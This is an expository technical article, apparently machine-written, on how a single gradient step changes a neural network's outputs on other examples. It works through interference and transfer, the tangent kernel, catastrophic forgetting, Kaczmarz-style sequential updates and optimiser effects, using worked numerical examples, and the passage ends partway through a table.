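# How a gradient step on one training example changes a neural network's outputs on others

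## What a single-example update is, and what counts as interference

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. It takes a list of numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and computes another list of numbers as output. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs are close to those specified by a set of examples. Because every input goes through the same weights, an adjustment that corrects the output for one example generally changes the outputs for others too. Researchers have studied harmful changes of this kind since the late 1980s under the names interference and catastrophic forgetting. The changes can also be helpful, and without helpful changes a network could not generalise, meaning give good answers for inputs outside its training examples.

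### From weights to a gradient step

Each unit in a neural network multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and usually adds an adjustable constant, which also counts as a weight. The sum is the unit's pre-activation. The unit then applies a fixed nonlinear function to the pre-activation (a common one replaces negative values with zero) and passes the result to the next layer of units. A small network for reading handwritten digits might feed 784 pixel values to 15 units, and feed their results to 10 output units, one for each digit. This network has just under 12,000 weights, and it uses the same ones for a picture of a 3 as for a picture of an 8.

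A training example is an input together with a target, the output it should produce. The loss is a number that measures how far the actual output lies from the target, for instance half the squared difference. For each weight one can work out how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly, and the list of all these rates is the gradient. Moving every weight a short way against its own rate lowers the loss:

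θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, ∇L(θ) for the gradient of the loss at those weights, and η for the step size, also called the learning rate. The step has to be small because the gradient describes the loss only near the current weights. It also shouldn't remove the whole error on one example, because the same weights have to work for all the examples, and a learner that fully corrected each one in turn would never settle on a balance between them.

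Averaging the loss over the entire training set before each step is slow when the set is large, so stochastic gradient descent averages over a sample of B examples, called a mini-batch. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, write the rule in this form and call B = 1 the extreme case. This is the single-example update, which computes the gradient on one example and changes the weights once. It is the easiest case to reason about because the whole change comes from one known example. It also works in practice. Marek and colleagues found that language models train stably at batch size one, in a study that trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters (weights) from scratch.

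Modern practice complicates the idea of a single-example update in two ways. First, an "example" for a language model is a stretch of text, and the model predicts every next token (a word or piece of a word) in it. The smallest model in that study read 512 tokens at a time, so even a batch of one averages over hundreds of predictions. Second, many optimisers, such as Adam, use a running average of past gradients to compute each step. The change in the weights then depends partly on earlier examples, whereas under the plain rule above it depends only on the current one.

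### A lookup table and a network

The simplest system that can learn from examples is a table with one entry for each possible input. Correcting the answer for one input changes only that entry, so it never interferes with the answers for other inputs. The table also doesn't generalise, because an entry keeps its starting value until the learner sees an example of that input, however many similar entries it has corrected.

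French (1997), in *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks*, placed lookup tables and networks at opposite ends of a spectrum. Tables are completely stable when new information arrives, but they cannot handle unfamiliar inputs or damaged versions of familiar ones. Networks can handle both, but new information easily disrupts them.

A coarser table shows how the coupling arises. Suppose a task has 1,000 possible situations in a row, each with a value to estimate, and the learner stores only ten numbers, one for each block of 100. An update for one situation shifts the estimates for the other 99 in its block by the same amount and leaves the remaining 900 unchanged. If the true values within a block are alike, correcting one estimate also corrects the other 99. If they differ, correcting one estimate makes others worse, and no choice of ten numbers gets all 1,000 right. In a neural network,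 how strongly an update for one input changes the output for another depends on both inputs and the current weights rather than on fixed blocks, so it changes during training.

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error how good each situation (or state) is, moving from tables to networks has long caused trouble. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists among the field's practical pitfalls the assumption that a method that converges with a table will also converge with a network. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points out that the problem already appears when the estimate is a weighted sum of features. Temporal-difference learning corrects the estimate for one state using the estimate for the state that follows it. If the agent learns this way from behaviour other than its own policy, its estimates are not guaranteed to converge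 to the right values. Part of the problem is that the two estimates share weights, so correcting the first can also change the second, which the first is supposed to match.

### Names for the effects

A single unit with two inputs, no added constant and no nonlinear function can illustrate the terms. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both weights start at zero, the loss is half the squared error, and the step size is 0.1. The training example has input (1, 1) and target 1. The output is 0, so the residual, which for this loss is the output minus the target, is −1. The gradient is the residual times the input, (−1, −1), so the update raises both weights to 0.1. The table shows the update's effect on this example and on three others that were not used to compute it.

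| Input | Target | Output before and after | Loss before and after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the example trained on | 1 | 0 → 0.2 | 0.5 → 0.32 | intended correction |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 → 0.1 | 0.5 → 0.405 | transfer |
| (1, 0) | −1 | 0 → 0.1 | 0.5 → 0.605 | interference |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 0 → 0 | 0.5 → 0.5 | none |

A cross-example effect is any change in the output or loss on one input caused by an update on another. The effect is transfer if it lowers the loss on the input that was not trained on, and interference if it raises that loss. The two rows for the input (1, 0) differ only in their targets. The update raises the output by 0.1 in both, so whether the effect is transfer or interference depends on the target.

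In the last row, the input (1, −1) uses both of the weights that the update changed, but its output does not change because the two weight increases cancel out. Shared weights make a cross-example effect possible, but they do not determine its size.

Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, multiply the loss gradients of two examples weight by weight and add up the products. They call a positive sum transfer and a negative sum interference. For small steps, this agrees with the definition by loss. The sum is the same whichever example comes first, so if a small step on one example harms another, a small step on the other harms the first.

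Papers differ in how they use the word "interference". Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, use it for effects of either sign, which they call constructive and destructive interference, so a high value in their sense can be beneficial. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* treats interference as a form of generalisation that causes instability when an update at one state influences others too much.

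Whether a study detects interference also depends on what it measures. A classifier picks the label with the highest output, and a small shift in the outputs seldom changes which label that is. Accuracy can therefore stay the same even when the losses have changed.

### One step, a shuffled pass, and one body of material after another

The harm from a single step is usually slight. What becomes of it depends on the steps that follow.

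Ordinary training goes through the whole set of examples many times, in random order. With ten thousand examples and one example per update, roughly ten thousand other updates separate one visit to an example from the next. Each of them may slightly undo or add to what the network had learned about that example. But because each pass includes every example, many small steps together move the weights approximately as gradient descent on the average loss would. Some interference is therefore part of finding weights that suit all the examples together.

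The two-weight unit shows this. Alternating updates between its first example, input (1, 1) with target 1, and the one that suffered interference, input (1, 0) with target −1, bring the weights towards −1 and 2, which give the right output for both. So two examples can interfere at one step even when some weights fit both. Interference means only that, at the current weights, the direction of steepest descent for one example's loss increases the loss on the other.

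If we now train the same unit on the first example until its error is gone, and only then on the second, the first stage ends with both weights at 0.5. The second example's second input is zero, so training on it changes only the first weight, which falls to −1. The output for the first example is now −0.5 where it should be 1, and its loss is 1.125, more than twice the 0.5 it had before any training. The examples, the unit and the step size are the same as before, but because of the new order, interference that was harmless now erases everything learned in the first stage.

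Catastrophic forgetting is interference on a large scale, where training on new material causes a large loss of performance on earlier material. French draws on McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly's (1995) distinction between focused learning, where new information comes on its own, and interleaved learning, where it comes mixed with the old. He adds that the old information can disappear however slowly the new information is learned, unless something keeps bringing it back. The two-weight unit also reaches the same bad weights with a smaller step size, only later.

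Evidence from one of these time scales is therefore weak evidence, on its own, about another. Interference measured after one step might disappear over a shuffled pass, and a network that trains well on shuffled data might still forget badly when the data comes in blocks.

### Where the name came from

The term goes back to psychologists who used networks as models of human memory. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network one set of addition facts and then another, and found that it soon forgot the first. They called this catastrophic interference. People working with such networks expected new learning to disturb old learning to some degree, but were surprised by how abrupt and complete the loss could be. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found rapid forgetting of well-learned items in models of how people recognise things they have studied.

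This was awkward for a theory of memory, because people mostly forget gradually. In French's example, someone who has learned about penguins can go on to learn about mice or tractors without having to keep looking at penguins. The problem has persisted beyond the small networks of that period. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes deep networks as almost completely lacking the human ability to keep learning new things without forgetting old ones.

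French's explanation of forgetting has shaped much of the later work. A network stores what it knows in overlapping patterns of activity, all produced by the same weights. This overlap lets it respond sensibly to inputs it has never seen, but also lets every new update disrupt old knowledge. If French is right, forgetting comes from the same property that makes networks useful. He notes, however, that some memory models with distributed, overlapping storage forget only gradually, which he attributes to the way they keep new and old representations partly separate while still letting the old ones influence how new ones form. Overlap is a matter of degree, so a network may be able to have enough of it to generalise without putting everything it has learned at risk.

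The wider problem is the stability–plasticity dilemma. A learning system has to be plastic enough to take in new information and stable enough to keep what it has. French credits the name to Carpenter and Grossberg (1987) and traces an older label, sensitivity–stability, to Hebb (1949). Riemer and colleagues object that people usually treat the dilemma only as a matter of protecting old memories from new learning. Letting examples share fewer weights gives that protection, but shared weights are also how current learning could help later learning. They instead describe a trade-off between transfer and interference that applies both forward and backward in time.

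How much of this matters in a real network is an empirical question. Answering it requires knowing how large an effect a single update has on other examples in networks with millions or billions of weights. It also requires knowing what determines the sign of that effect, which in the two-weight unit depended on both the inputs and the targets. Finally, we need to know whether the effects of many updates cancel or accumulate, and how much that depends on the order of the examples.

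The hardest question to settle may be whether one can reduce interference without also reducing generalisation. French's diagnosis suggests that some generalisation would be lost, but the relation may differ between settings. Bengio and colleagues, who use "interference" for effects of either sign, found that lower interference went with a smaller gap between training and test performance in supervised classification, but with a larger gap in temporal-difference learning.

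## How one step changes the outputs for other inputs

A gradient step on one example changes a single linear unit's output on another input by exactly the step size, times the error on the training example, times a measure of how similar the two inputs are. A formula of the same form is approximately correct for a deep network, but there the similarity depends on the weights as well as the inputs.

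### A single linear unit

The unit's output is f(x) = w·x, where w is its list of weights and the dot product w·x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient on an example with input x is r x, where r is the residual. The update subtracts η r x from the weights, so the output for any other input x′ changes by

Δf(x′) = −η r (x·x′)

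This formula accounts for the changes of 0.1, 0 and 0.2 in the two-weight unit's outputs. The training input (1, 1) has a dot product of 1 with (1, 0), 0 with (1, −1) and 2 with itself. The formula is exact for this unit at any step size, because the output is a linear function of the weights.

If the unit also has an adjustable constant, or bias, the dot product becomes x·x′ + 1, because the bias acts as a weight on an extra input that equals 1 for every example.

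A lookup table is a special case that represents each situation by a list with a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere, so any two different situations have a dot product of 0. In a coarse table, all the situations in a block share one list, so the dot product is 1 within the block and 0 outside it. Lan, Vasan and Mahmood (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions*, point out that sparse features, which are mostly zero for any given input, come close to the full table. Two dissimilar inputs are then unlikely to have the same features switched on. With raw pixel brightnesses, by contrast, an update on one picture moves the output in the same direction for every picture that shares a nonzero pixel with it, because no brightness is negative.

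### One layer of a deep network

For an input x, a layer in a deep network receives a list of numbers h(x) from the layer below and computes the pre-activations z(x) = W h(x) + b, where W holds the layer's weights and b its biases. Backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients, works backwards from the loss to find how fast the loss changes as each unit's pre-activation increases. These rates form the layer's error signal, δ(x). The gradient for the weight from input j to unit i is δᵢ(x) hⱼ(x), and the gradient for unit i's bias is δᵢ(x).

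After a step on x, the new weights and biases change the layer's pre-activations at x′ directly by

−η δ(x) (h(x)·h(x′) + 1)

This is the linear unit's formula with the error signal in place of the residual. The direct change is the same vector for every x′, scaled by the number in brackets. If the layer below replaces negative values with zero, as ReLU does, no entry of h is negative, so the number in brackets is at least 1, which comes from the bias. The update then moves the pre-activations for every input in the same direction as for the training example, even for inputs that activate none of the same units.

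In the bottom layer, h is the network's input, so the inner product of two examples' gradients in that layer is exactly the similarity of their inputs times the inner product of their error signals. *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (2026), a paper on choosing training demonstrations for robots, uses this result for the layer that takes a robot's observations as input.

In higher layers, the layer's input at x′ also changes, because the same step updates the weights of the layers below. If the input changes by Δh(x′), this adds W Δh(x′) to the change in the layer's pre-activations, where W is the layer's weight matrix. The product of the weight change and the input change also contributes, but it is proportional to η² and so becomes negligible for small steps.

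### Summing over the layers

What we want is the change in the network's output, which for now is a single number. Let s(x′) be the list of rates at which the output rises with each pre-activation in a given layer, when the input is x′. Multiplying a layer's direct change by these rates gives its contribution to the output, after passing through all the layers above. The error signal at x is the residual times the same kind of list, δ(x) = r s(x). Adding up the layers gives

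Δf(x′) ≈ −η r K(x, x′)

K(x, x′) = Σ over layers of (h(x)·h(x′) + 1) (s(x)·s(x′))

The changes passed up from lower layers need no separate term, because each s(x′) already includes the effect of everything above its layer.

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced K under the name "tangent kernel" and defined it as the inner product of the output's weight-gradients at two inputs. The definition works for any architecture, and the sum above is the form it takes in an ordinary layered network. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two inputs' forward activity going into a layer by the similarity of their backward sensitivity, which is how the output depends on that layer's units. A layer contributes strongly when both similarities are high and almost nothing when either is near zero.

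The kernel is symmetric by definition, so K(x, x′) equals K(x′, x). K(x, x) is a sum of squares, so it is never negative, which is why a small enough step moves the output at x towards its target. For two different inputs, the kernel can be positive or negative.

Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, use the kernel to define how similar two inputs are to a network. The ratio K(x, x′)/K(x, x) is how far the output at x′ moves for each unit of movement at x. They also consider the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. For networks without weight sharing whose last layer is linear, they prove that a cosine of 1, the maximum, implies equal outputs. So if such a network gives different outputs for two inputs, it cannot treat them as completely indistinguishable. A convolutional network applies the same weights at many places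 in an image, so its gradient adds up the contributions from all these places before the comparison. Two pictures can then count as similar even if the same shape appears in different positions.

Sparse activity does less to separate examples in a deep network than in a linear unit. For a network with one hidden layer, Lan and colleagues split the kernel into a part from the output weights and a part from the hidden weights. Sparse activity makes the first part small, but the second depends on the slopes of the nonlinear function rather than its values. For example, tanh is zero at zero but steepest there, so a tanh unit that outputs zero for one input can still couple that input to another. The slopes have to be sparse too to prevent this.

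The biases can also dominate how a step changes the outputs. Jacot and colleagues multiplied each bias by 0.1 to limit its influence, then broke down the kernel on 512 handwritten digits into patterns in which the outputs move together. In the strongest pattern, all the outputs moved by almost the same amount, and it was about 42 times as strong as the next. They report that with full-strength biases, the gap between these two patterns was about ten times bigger, which makes training harder.

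### A network with two hidden units

A small example uses the network f(x) = v·relu(Wx), with two inputs, two hidden units and no biases. The first hidden unit starts with weights (1, 0) and the second with (0, 1), so each receives one input. Both output weights in v start at 1. The loss is half the squared error, the step size is 0.1, and the training example is A = (1, −0.5) with target 0.

At A, the pre-activations are 1 and −0.5. ReLU turns the second into zero, so the output is 1 and the residual is 1. Only the first hidden unit is active, so only its input weights and output weight have a nonzero gradient. The update lowers the output weight from 1 to 0.9 and changes the input weights from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.05). The table compares the resulting outputs with the kernel formula's predictions.

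| Input | Kernel with A | Output before | Predicted output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, −0.5) | 2.25 | 1 | 0.775 | 0.7875 |
| B = (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.322 |
| C = (−1, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For B, the kernel has two parts. The first is the dot product of the hidden activities, which are (1, 0) at A and (0.6, 0.8) at B, giving 0.6. The second comes from the hidden layer and equals the dot product of the inputs, 0.2, because the first unit is active for both inputs and its output weight is 1. The second unit responds strongly to B but adds nothing because it is off for A.

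C is A with its signs reversed, so in a linear unit the output for C would have moved as far as the output for A, in the opposite direction. Here the output for C does not move, because the first hidden unit is off for C and the second is off for A, so the step changed no weight that C's output currently depends on. With an output bias, the step would have lowered both the bias and the output for C by 0.1.

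The exact formula for the hidden-layer part weights each hidden unit by its own squared output weight. With this weighting, the kernel between A and B is 0.8. Lan and colleagues instead multiply by the sum of all the squared output weights, including those of units that are off, which would make the kernel 1.0. Their argument about sparse slopes holds either way.

### When the loss on the other example rises

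The kernel gives the change in the output, but whether the change is transfer or interference also depends on where the other output ought to be. To first order, the loss on x′ changes by the residual there times the change in output:

ΔL(x′) ≈ −η r(x) r(x′) K(x, x′)

The effect is transfer if the product of the two residuals and the kernel is positive, and interference if it is negative. With a positive kernel, two examples help each other if both outputs are too high or both are too low, and harm each other if one is too high and the other too low. With a negative kernel, these effects are reversed.

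In the two-unit network, the step on A lowers the output at B from 1.4 to 1.322. The table shows how this changes the loss for three possible targets.

| Target for B | Residual at B | Loss before and after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 0.980 → 0.874 | transfer |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0.180 → 0.230 | interference |
| 1.4 | 0 | 0 → 0.003 | slight interference |

Suppose a network represents two pictures almost identically, but their targets differ, say 1 and 3. The outputs for both start near 0, which is too low, so a step on either picture also reduces the error on the other. Once the outputs pass 1, they are too high for the first picture and still too low for the second, so a step on one partly undoes the previous step on the other. The same pair of examples can therefore go from transfer to interference during training.

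Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) turned this rule into a training method in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*. For each layer, they wrote the inner product of two examples' gradients as the similarity of the layer's inputs times the similarity of the error signals. They gave more weight to training examples whose gradients agreed with those of a small, carefully labelled set. An example that resembles one in that set but has a gradient pointing in the opposite direction gets less weight, since its label may well be wrong.

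Conflict between similar examples can be useful if the labels contain random errors. Charpiat and colleagues trained a network to align satellite images with maps of buildings, using misaligned maps as training data. After three rounds of training and realignment, the median error fell from 18 pixels to 3.5. Their explanation is that similar inputs with different label errors pull the shared output in different directions, so it settles near the average. If the same input appears n times with independent label errors, averaging reduces the typical error by a factor of √n.

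In the last row of the table, B's output was already exactly right. Its residual is zero, so the gradient alignment and the first-order change in loss are both zero. The loss still rises by half the square of the change in output, because any change to a perfect output increases the loss. This rise is tiny for a small step, but B now has a nonzero residual, so a further step that lowers its output increases the loss to first order. A gradient alignment of zero therefore doesn't show that an example is safe from interference, since the network may have already learned it.

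*SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) derives the corresponding result for language models that should keep their present behaviour on some set of prompts. It measures drift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For small updates, the drift grows with the square of the change in the weights, so halving an update cuts the drift to about a quarter. The drift also depends on the direction of the change, because changing some combinations of weights barely affects the model's answers to those prompts.

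### Classifiers and probabilities

A classifier has an output for each label, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. Because the probabilities have to add up to 1, pushing one of them up pushes the others down, and the single-output formula needs an extra factor. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, write the effect of a step on x as

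Δ log π(x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x)

where π(x′) is the list of probabilities for x′. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls the three factors normalisation (A), similarity (K) and prediction gap (G).

The three factors are easiest to follow from right to left. G, the residual at the training example, is the network's current probabilities minus a list with 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest. It is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability, and it shrinks toward zero as that probability approaches 1. Using a different loss function changes G but not the other two factors.

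K is the tangent kernel, now a matrix with one row and one column per label. Each entry measures how strongly a push on one logit at x moves the same logit or another one at x′.

A depends only on the current probabilities at x′. From the change in each logit, it subtracts the average change over all labels, weighted by their probabilities. Raising every logit by the same amount would leave the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between the logit changes affect them.

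Suppose a network classifies pictures as 4s, 9s or 1s, and takes a step on a picture of a 4. It currently gives this picture probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for the three labels. Suppose also that each logit at x affects only the same logit at x′, by the same amount for every label. This is exactly true if the step changes only the output layer. If the step size times the kernel is 0.1, the step has the following effect on a picture of a 9.

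| Label | Residual at the 4 | Logit change at the 9 | Probability at the 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.5 | +0.05 | 0.300 → 0.318 |
| 9 | 0.4 | −0.04 | 0.600 → 0.582 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 0.100 → 0.100 |

The network now assigns a slightly higher probability to 4 when shown the 9. If it had started with a probability of 0.998 for the correct label, the same changes in the logits would have lowered that probability by only about 0.0001. A single step has little effect on the probabilities of a confident prediction, even when it changes the logits.

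Ren and Sutherland illustrate the same behaviour with a small network trained on handwritten digits, using a large step size to make the changes visible. A step on an image of a 4 raises the probability of the label "4" for other 4s and for 9s that look like 4s. That probability changes little for images that look very different. Language models also use a softmax to compute the probabilities for each token, and the same decomposition applies, with a sum over the tokens of the training text.

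For the correct label at x′, the normalisation factor equals minus the residual at x′, so the cross-entropy there changes by approximately −η G(x′)·K(x′, x)G(x). For classifiers too, the sign of the change depends on the errors at both examples and on the kernel between them.

### Where the first-order account fails

All the approximate formulas above treat the output as a linear function of the weights over one step, so their error grows with the square of the step size. In the two-unit network, the prediction at A was off by 0.0125 with a step size of 0.1. With a step size of 0.5, it is off by 25 times as much. The formula predicts an output of −0.125, past the target of 0, but the actual output is 0.1875, which is short of the target. The error comes from the product of the changes in the two layers, which the formula leaves out.

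A more accurate account adds a term for the curvature of the loss, but takes much more computation. *OptiSelect* (Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi, 2026) includes such a term when choosing which texts a language model should train on next. The term lowers the score of a text that pushes the weights the same way as others already chosen for that step. Because the full matrix of curvatures is too large to compute, *OptiSelect* replaces it with the identity matrix.

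The formula fails in a different way when a step switches a ReLU unit on or off. In the two-unit network, before the step on A, the first hidden unit's pre-activation at the input D = (−0.02, 1) is −0.02, so the unit is off. A and D share no active unit, so the kernel between them is zero and the formula predicts no change. But the step on A changes the first unit's weights to (0.9, 0.05), which raises its pre-activation at D to 0.032. The unit switches on, and the output at D rises from 1 to 1.0288. Smaller steps make such switches rarer, but an input can always lie close enough to the boundary for one to happen.

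The optimiser also affects how a step changes other outputs. Adam and AdamW, which are standard for language models, divide a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. A weight with consistently small gradients therefore takes larger steps than it would under plain gradient descent. If P stands for this rescaling, the kernel becomes the inner product of the gradient at x′ with P times the gradient at x. *OPUS* (2026) notes that scoring training examples by their raw gradients implicitly assumes plain gradient descent.

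Rescaling each component of the gradient can turn transfer into interference. Take a linear unit and the inputs x = (3, −1) and x′ = (1, 2), with both outputs too low. The inputs' dot product is 1, so a plain gradient step on x raises both outputs. But Yang and Littwin (2023) observe in *Tensor Programs IVb* that Adam's first step uses almost only the sign of each gradient component. The signs of x are (1, −1), and their dot product with x′ is −1, so Adam's first step on x raises the output for x but lowers the output for x′.

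*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) derives a kernel for such sign-based steps, as a model of Adam early in fine-tuning. Unlike with the plain kernel, only the sign of the residual matters, so a step on an example with a tiny error changes the outputs for other inputs as much as a step on one with a large error. The kernel is also no longer symmetric. In the two-unit network, the plain kernel between A and B is 0.8 in both directions, while the sign-based kernel is 0.4 for the effect on B of a step on A and 1.5 for the effect on A of a step on B. Later in training, Adam's rescaling depends mostly on earlier gradients and changes slowly. If it stays fixed, the kernel is symmetric again, though still different from the plain one.

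Past gradients can also outweigh the current one. The optimiser Lion uses only the sign of a mixture of past and present gradients. If the past gradients dominate, the signs are nearly the same whichever example is next. Fan and colleagues prove that, under this condition, their scores barely differ between examples. The step still changes the outputs for other inputs, but hardly any of the change is due to the current example.

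Even for plain gradient descent, a kernel value is correct only for the current weights. Jacot and colleagues prove that, with a smooth nonlinear activation function, the kernel stays constant throughout training in the limit of infinite width. At finite widths it changes during training. In their experiments with four-layer networks, 200 steps visibly enlarged the kernel when the hidden layers had 500 units, but left it almost unchanged when they had 10,000.

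## What theory says about many steps in sequence

For a model whose output is linear in its weights, the one-step formula is exact, and applying it repeatedly describes a whole training run. A long run can eventually fit every example even if each update worsens the fit to the previous example, though conflicting targets or overly large steps can prevent this. The same theory applies to deep networks only while their tangent kernel stays roughly constant.

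### Two examples in turn

A simple case is a linear unit with two weights that start at zero, no bias, and half the squared error as its loss. Example A has input (1, 0) and target 1. Example B has input (0.8, 0.6) and target −1. Both inputs have length 1, so a step size of 1 removes the whole error on the current example. The table shows four updates that alternate between A and B, where each error is the output minus the target.

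| Update | Weights afterwards | Error on A | Error on B | Distance from (1, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | (0, 0) | −1 | 1 | 3.16 |
| on A | (1, 0) | 0 | 1.8 | 3 |
| on B | (−0.44, −1.08) | −1.44 | 0 | 2.4 |
| on A | (1, −1.08) | 0 | 1.152 | 1.92 |
| on B | (0.078, −1.771) | −0.922 | 0 | 1.536 |

Every update in the table causes interference. The first raises the error on B from 1 to 1.8, and each later one creates an error on an example the unit had just fitted perfectly. But these errors shrink in size from 1.8 to 1.44 to 1.152, each 0.8 times the one before, where 0.8 is the cosine of the angle between the two inputs. An update that removes an error r on one example moves the output for the other by −0.8r, and because the other example had no error left, its new error is −0.8r.

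If we draw each pair of weights as a point in a plane, the pairs that fit A form one line and the pairs that fit B form another. The lines cross at (1, −3), the only pair that fits both examples. Each update moves the weights to the nearest point on one of the lines. This never takes them further from the crossing point, so the distance in the last column keeps falling even as the loss on the other example rises.

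Convergence is slow when the inputs are similar but their targets differ. In this example, it takes 25 updates to bring both errors below 0.01. If the cosine were 0.99 and the targets were unchanged, it would take more than 500.

### The Kaczmarz method and repeated tasks

Stefan Kaczmarz published this procedure in 1937 to solve systems of linear equations. It takes one equation at a time and moves to the nearest point that satisfies it. For a linear unit, each training example is such an equation, with the weights as the unknowns. Stochastic gradient descent is identical to the Kaczmarz method when the step size is 1 divided by the squared length of the current input (*Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026). *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) describes the Kaczmarz method as the earliest known example of stochastic gradient descent.

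*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) uses the connection to study forgetting. A linear model learns a series of tasks, each a set of examples that many different weight vectors could fit. It trains on each task until it fits that task perfectly, then moves to the next without keeping any old examples. If each task is a single example, this is the Kaczmarz method. With larger tasks, each round of training moves the weights to the nearest weight vector that fits the whole task. The paper defines forgetting as the average squared error on the tasks seen so far, and assumes that some weight vector of length at most 1 fits every task.

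Even under this favourable assumption, a bad task order can bring forgetting arbitrarily close to its maximum if the model sees each task only once. In the example that proves this, consecutive tasks are very similar, so training on each one brings the weights only slightly closer to a joint solution. Most of the tasks are close to the first one, and the solutions of the last task lie almost at right angles to theirs, so the final weights fit most of the earlier tasks badly.

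If the tasks keep recurring, forgetting eventually shrinks toward zero. Evron and colleagues prove that when T tasks repeat in a fixed cycle, the worst-case forgetting after k rounds is at most about T²/√k. When the order is random, the average forgetting is at most proportional to d/k, where d is the number of weights, regardless of how many tasks there are. They also tested both orders on 128 single-example tasks designed to be hard for the cycle, and the random order led to less forgetting.

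Later work has tightened the guarantee for random orders. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) proved that fitting a whole task is equivalent to a single gradient step on a modified loss, and used this to derive the first bound that does not depend on d. That bound shrinks as k^(−1/4), where k is the number of rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (2026) improved the rate to k^(−3/4). Dereziński and Dong, with the help of AI models, then reached the best possible rate, 1/k, at which doubling the number of rounds halves the bound.

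How similarity affects forgetting depends on how often the tasks recur. For two tasks whose solutions differ by a single angle θ, Evron and colleagues show that the worst-case forgetting after k rounds is

½ (cos²θ)^(k−1) (1 − cos²θ)

Identical tasks cause no forgetting, and neither do tasks at right angles. After one round on each task (k = 2), forgetting is worst when the tasks are at 45°. After ten rounds on each, the worst angle is about 13°. Similar tasks disturb each other less at first, but each round removes less of the remaining error. In 2021, Doan, Bennani and colleagues concluded that more similar tasks carry a higher risk of forgetting. Evron and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a looser bound in that earlier work.

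The limit on the length of the joint solution rules out pairs of tasks with nearly identical inputs and very different targets, because only large weights can produce very different outputs from such inputs. Training on similar inputs therefore does little harm at first only if their targets are similar too. In the two-example sequence, raising the cosine between the inputs to 0.99 moves the joint solution from (1, −3) to about (1, −14.1).

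### Targets that conflict

All these results assume that some weights fit every example. Suppose the input (1, 0) appears sometimes with target 1 and sometimes with target −1. The lines of weights that fit the two targets are parallel, so no weights fit both. With a step size of 1, the output on this input jumps between 1 and −1 for as long as training lasts.

A smaller step size makes the jumps smaller but doesn't eliminate them. If the two versions alternate and the step size is 0.1, the output eventually alternates between about 0.053 and −0.053, on either side of 0, which is the average of the targets and the best single answer. Random errors in the targets have a similar effect. Each update partly fits the error in the latest target, so the weights keep moving however long training has lasted. Because the weights are shared, these errors also affect the outputs for other inputs.

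Full corrections therefore converge only when the examples are consistent, and most real data sets contain some noise.

### How a new example shifts the targets of earlier ones

*Implicit Target Shift in Online Learning* (Li and Hiratani, 2026) analyzes what a single pass of one-example updates computes in kernel regression. The model is a weighted sum of fixed features of the input, and the kernel k(x, x′) is the dot product of the features of x and x′. An offline learner fits all the examples at once, usually with a small penalty γ on large weights. An online learner starts from zero and takes one gradient step on each example as it arrives.

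They proved that the online learner ends up with exactly the function that the offline learner would have found from the same inputs with different targets. They call these the effective targets. When a new example arrives, the effective target of each earlier example i shifts by

−η e_new k(x_new, x_i)

where e_new is the error on the new example before the update. A new example that the model already predicts well leaves the earlier effective targets almost unchanged. A badly predicted one shifts those of its neighbours, by an amount that depends on the kernel. Li and Hiratani show this for a curve fitted to noisy points, where one new point dragged down the effective targets near it and left distant ones where they were.

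The shift has the same size as the change in the model's output at x_i under the one-step formula. When the offline penalty is negligible, an example's effective target is the model's current output for it. The theorem is then mostly a new way to interpret the one-step formula, in which interference amounts to training on wrong labels. Li and Hiratani also use this interpretation in practice by changing the targets in advance to cancel the shift.

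Their analysis also explains why order matters. In both kinds of learning, the final function is a sum over the training examples, f(x) = Σ aᵢ k(xᵢ, x), and the two differ in how they set the coefficients aᵢ:

- offline: a = Y (γI + K)⁻¹
- online: a = Y (I/η + K^U)⁻¹

Here Y is the row of targets, I is the identity matrix, and K is the table of kernel values between all pairs of training examples. K^U is K with every entry on or below the diagonal set to zero, which leaves only the kernel values between each example and those that came before it. An online learner sets an example's coefficient once, when the example arrives, so the coefficient can depend on earlier examples but not on later ones. Changing the order of the examples changes which entries of K are set to zero.

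The two earlier examples have a kernel value of 0.8 with each other and 1 with themselves. The table compares a single pass with a step size of 1 to offline learning without a penalty.

| Training | Coefficients of A and B | Output for A (target 1) | Output for B (target −1) |
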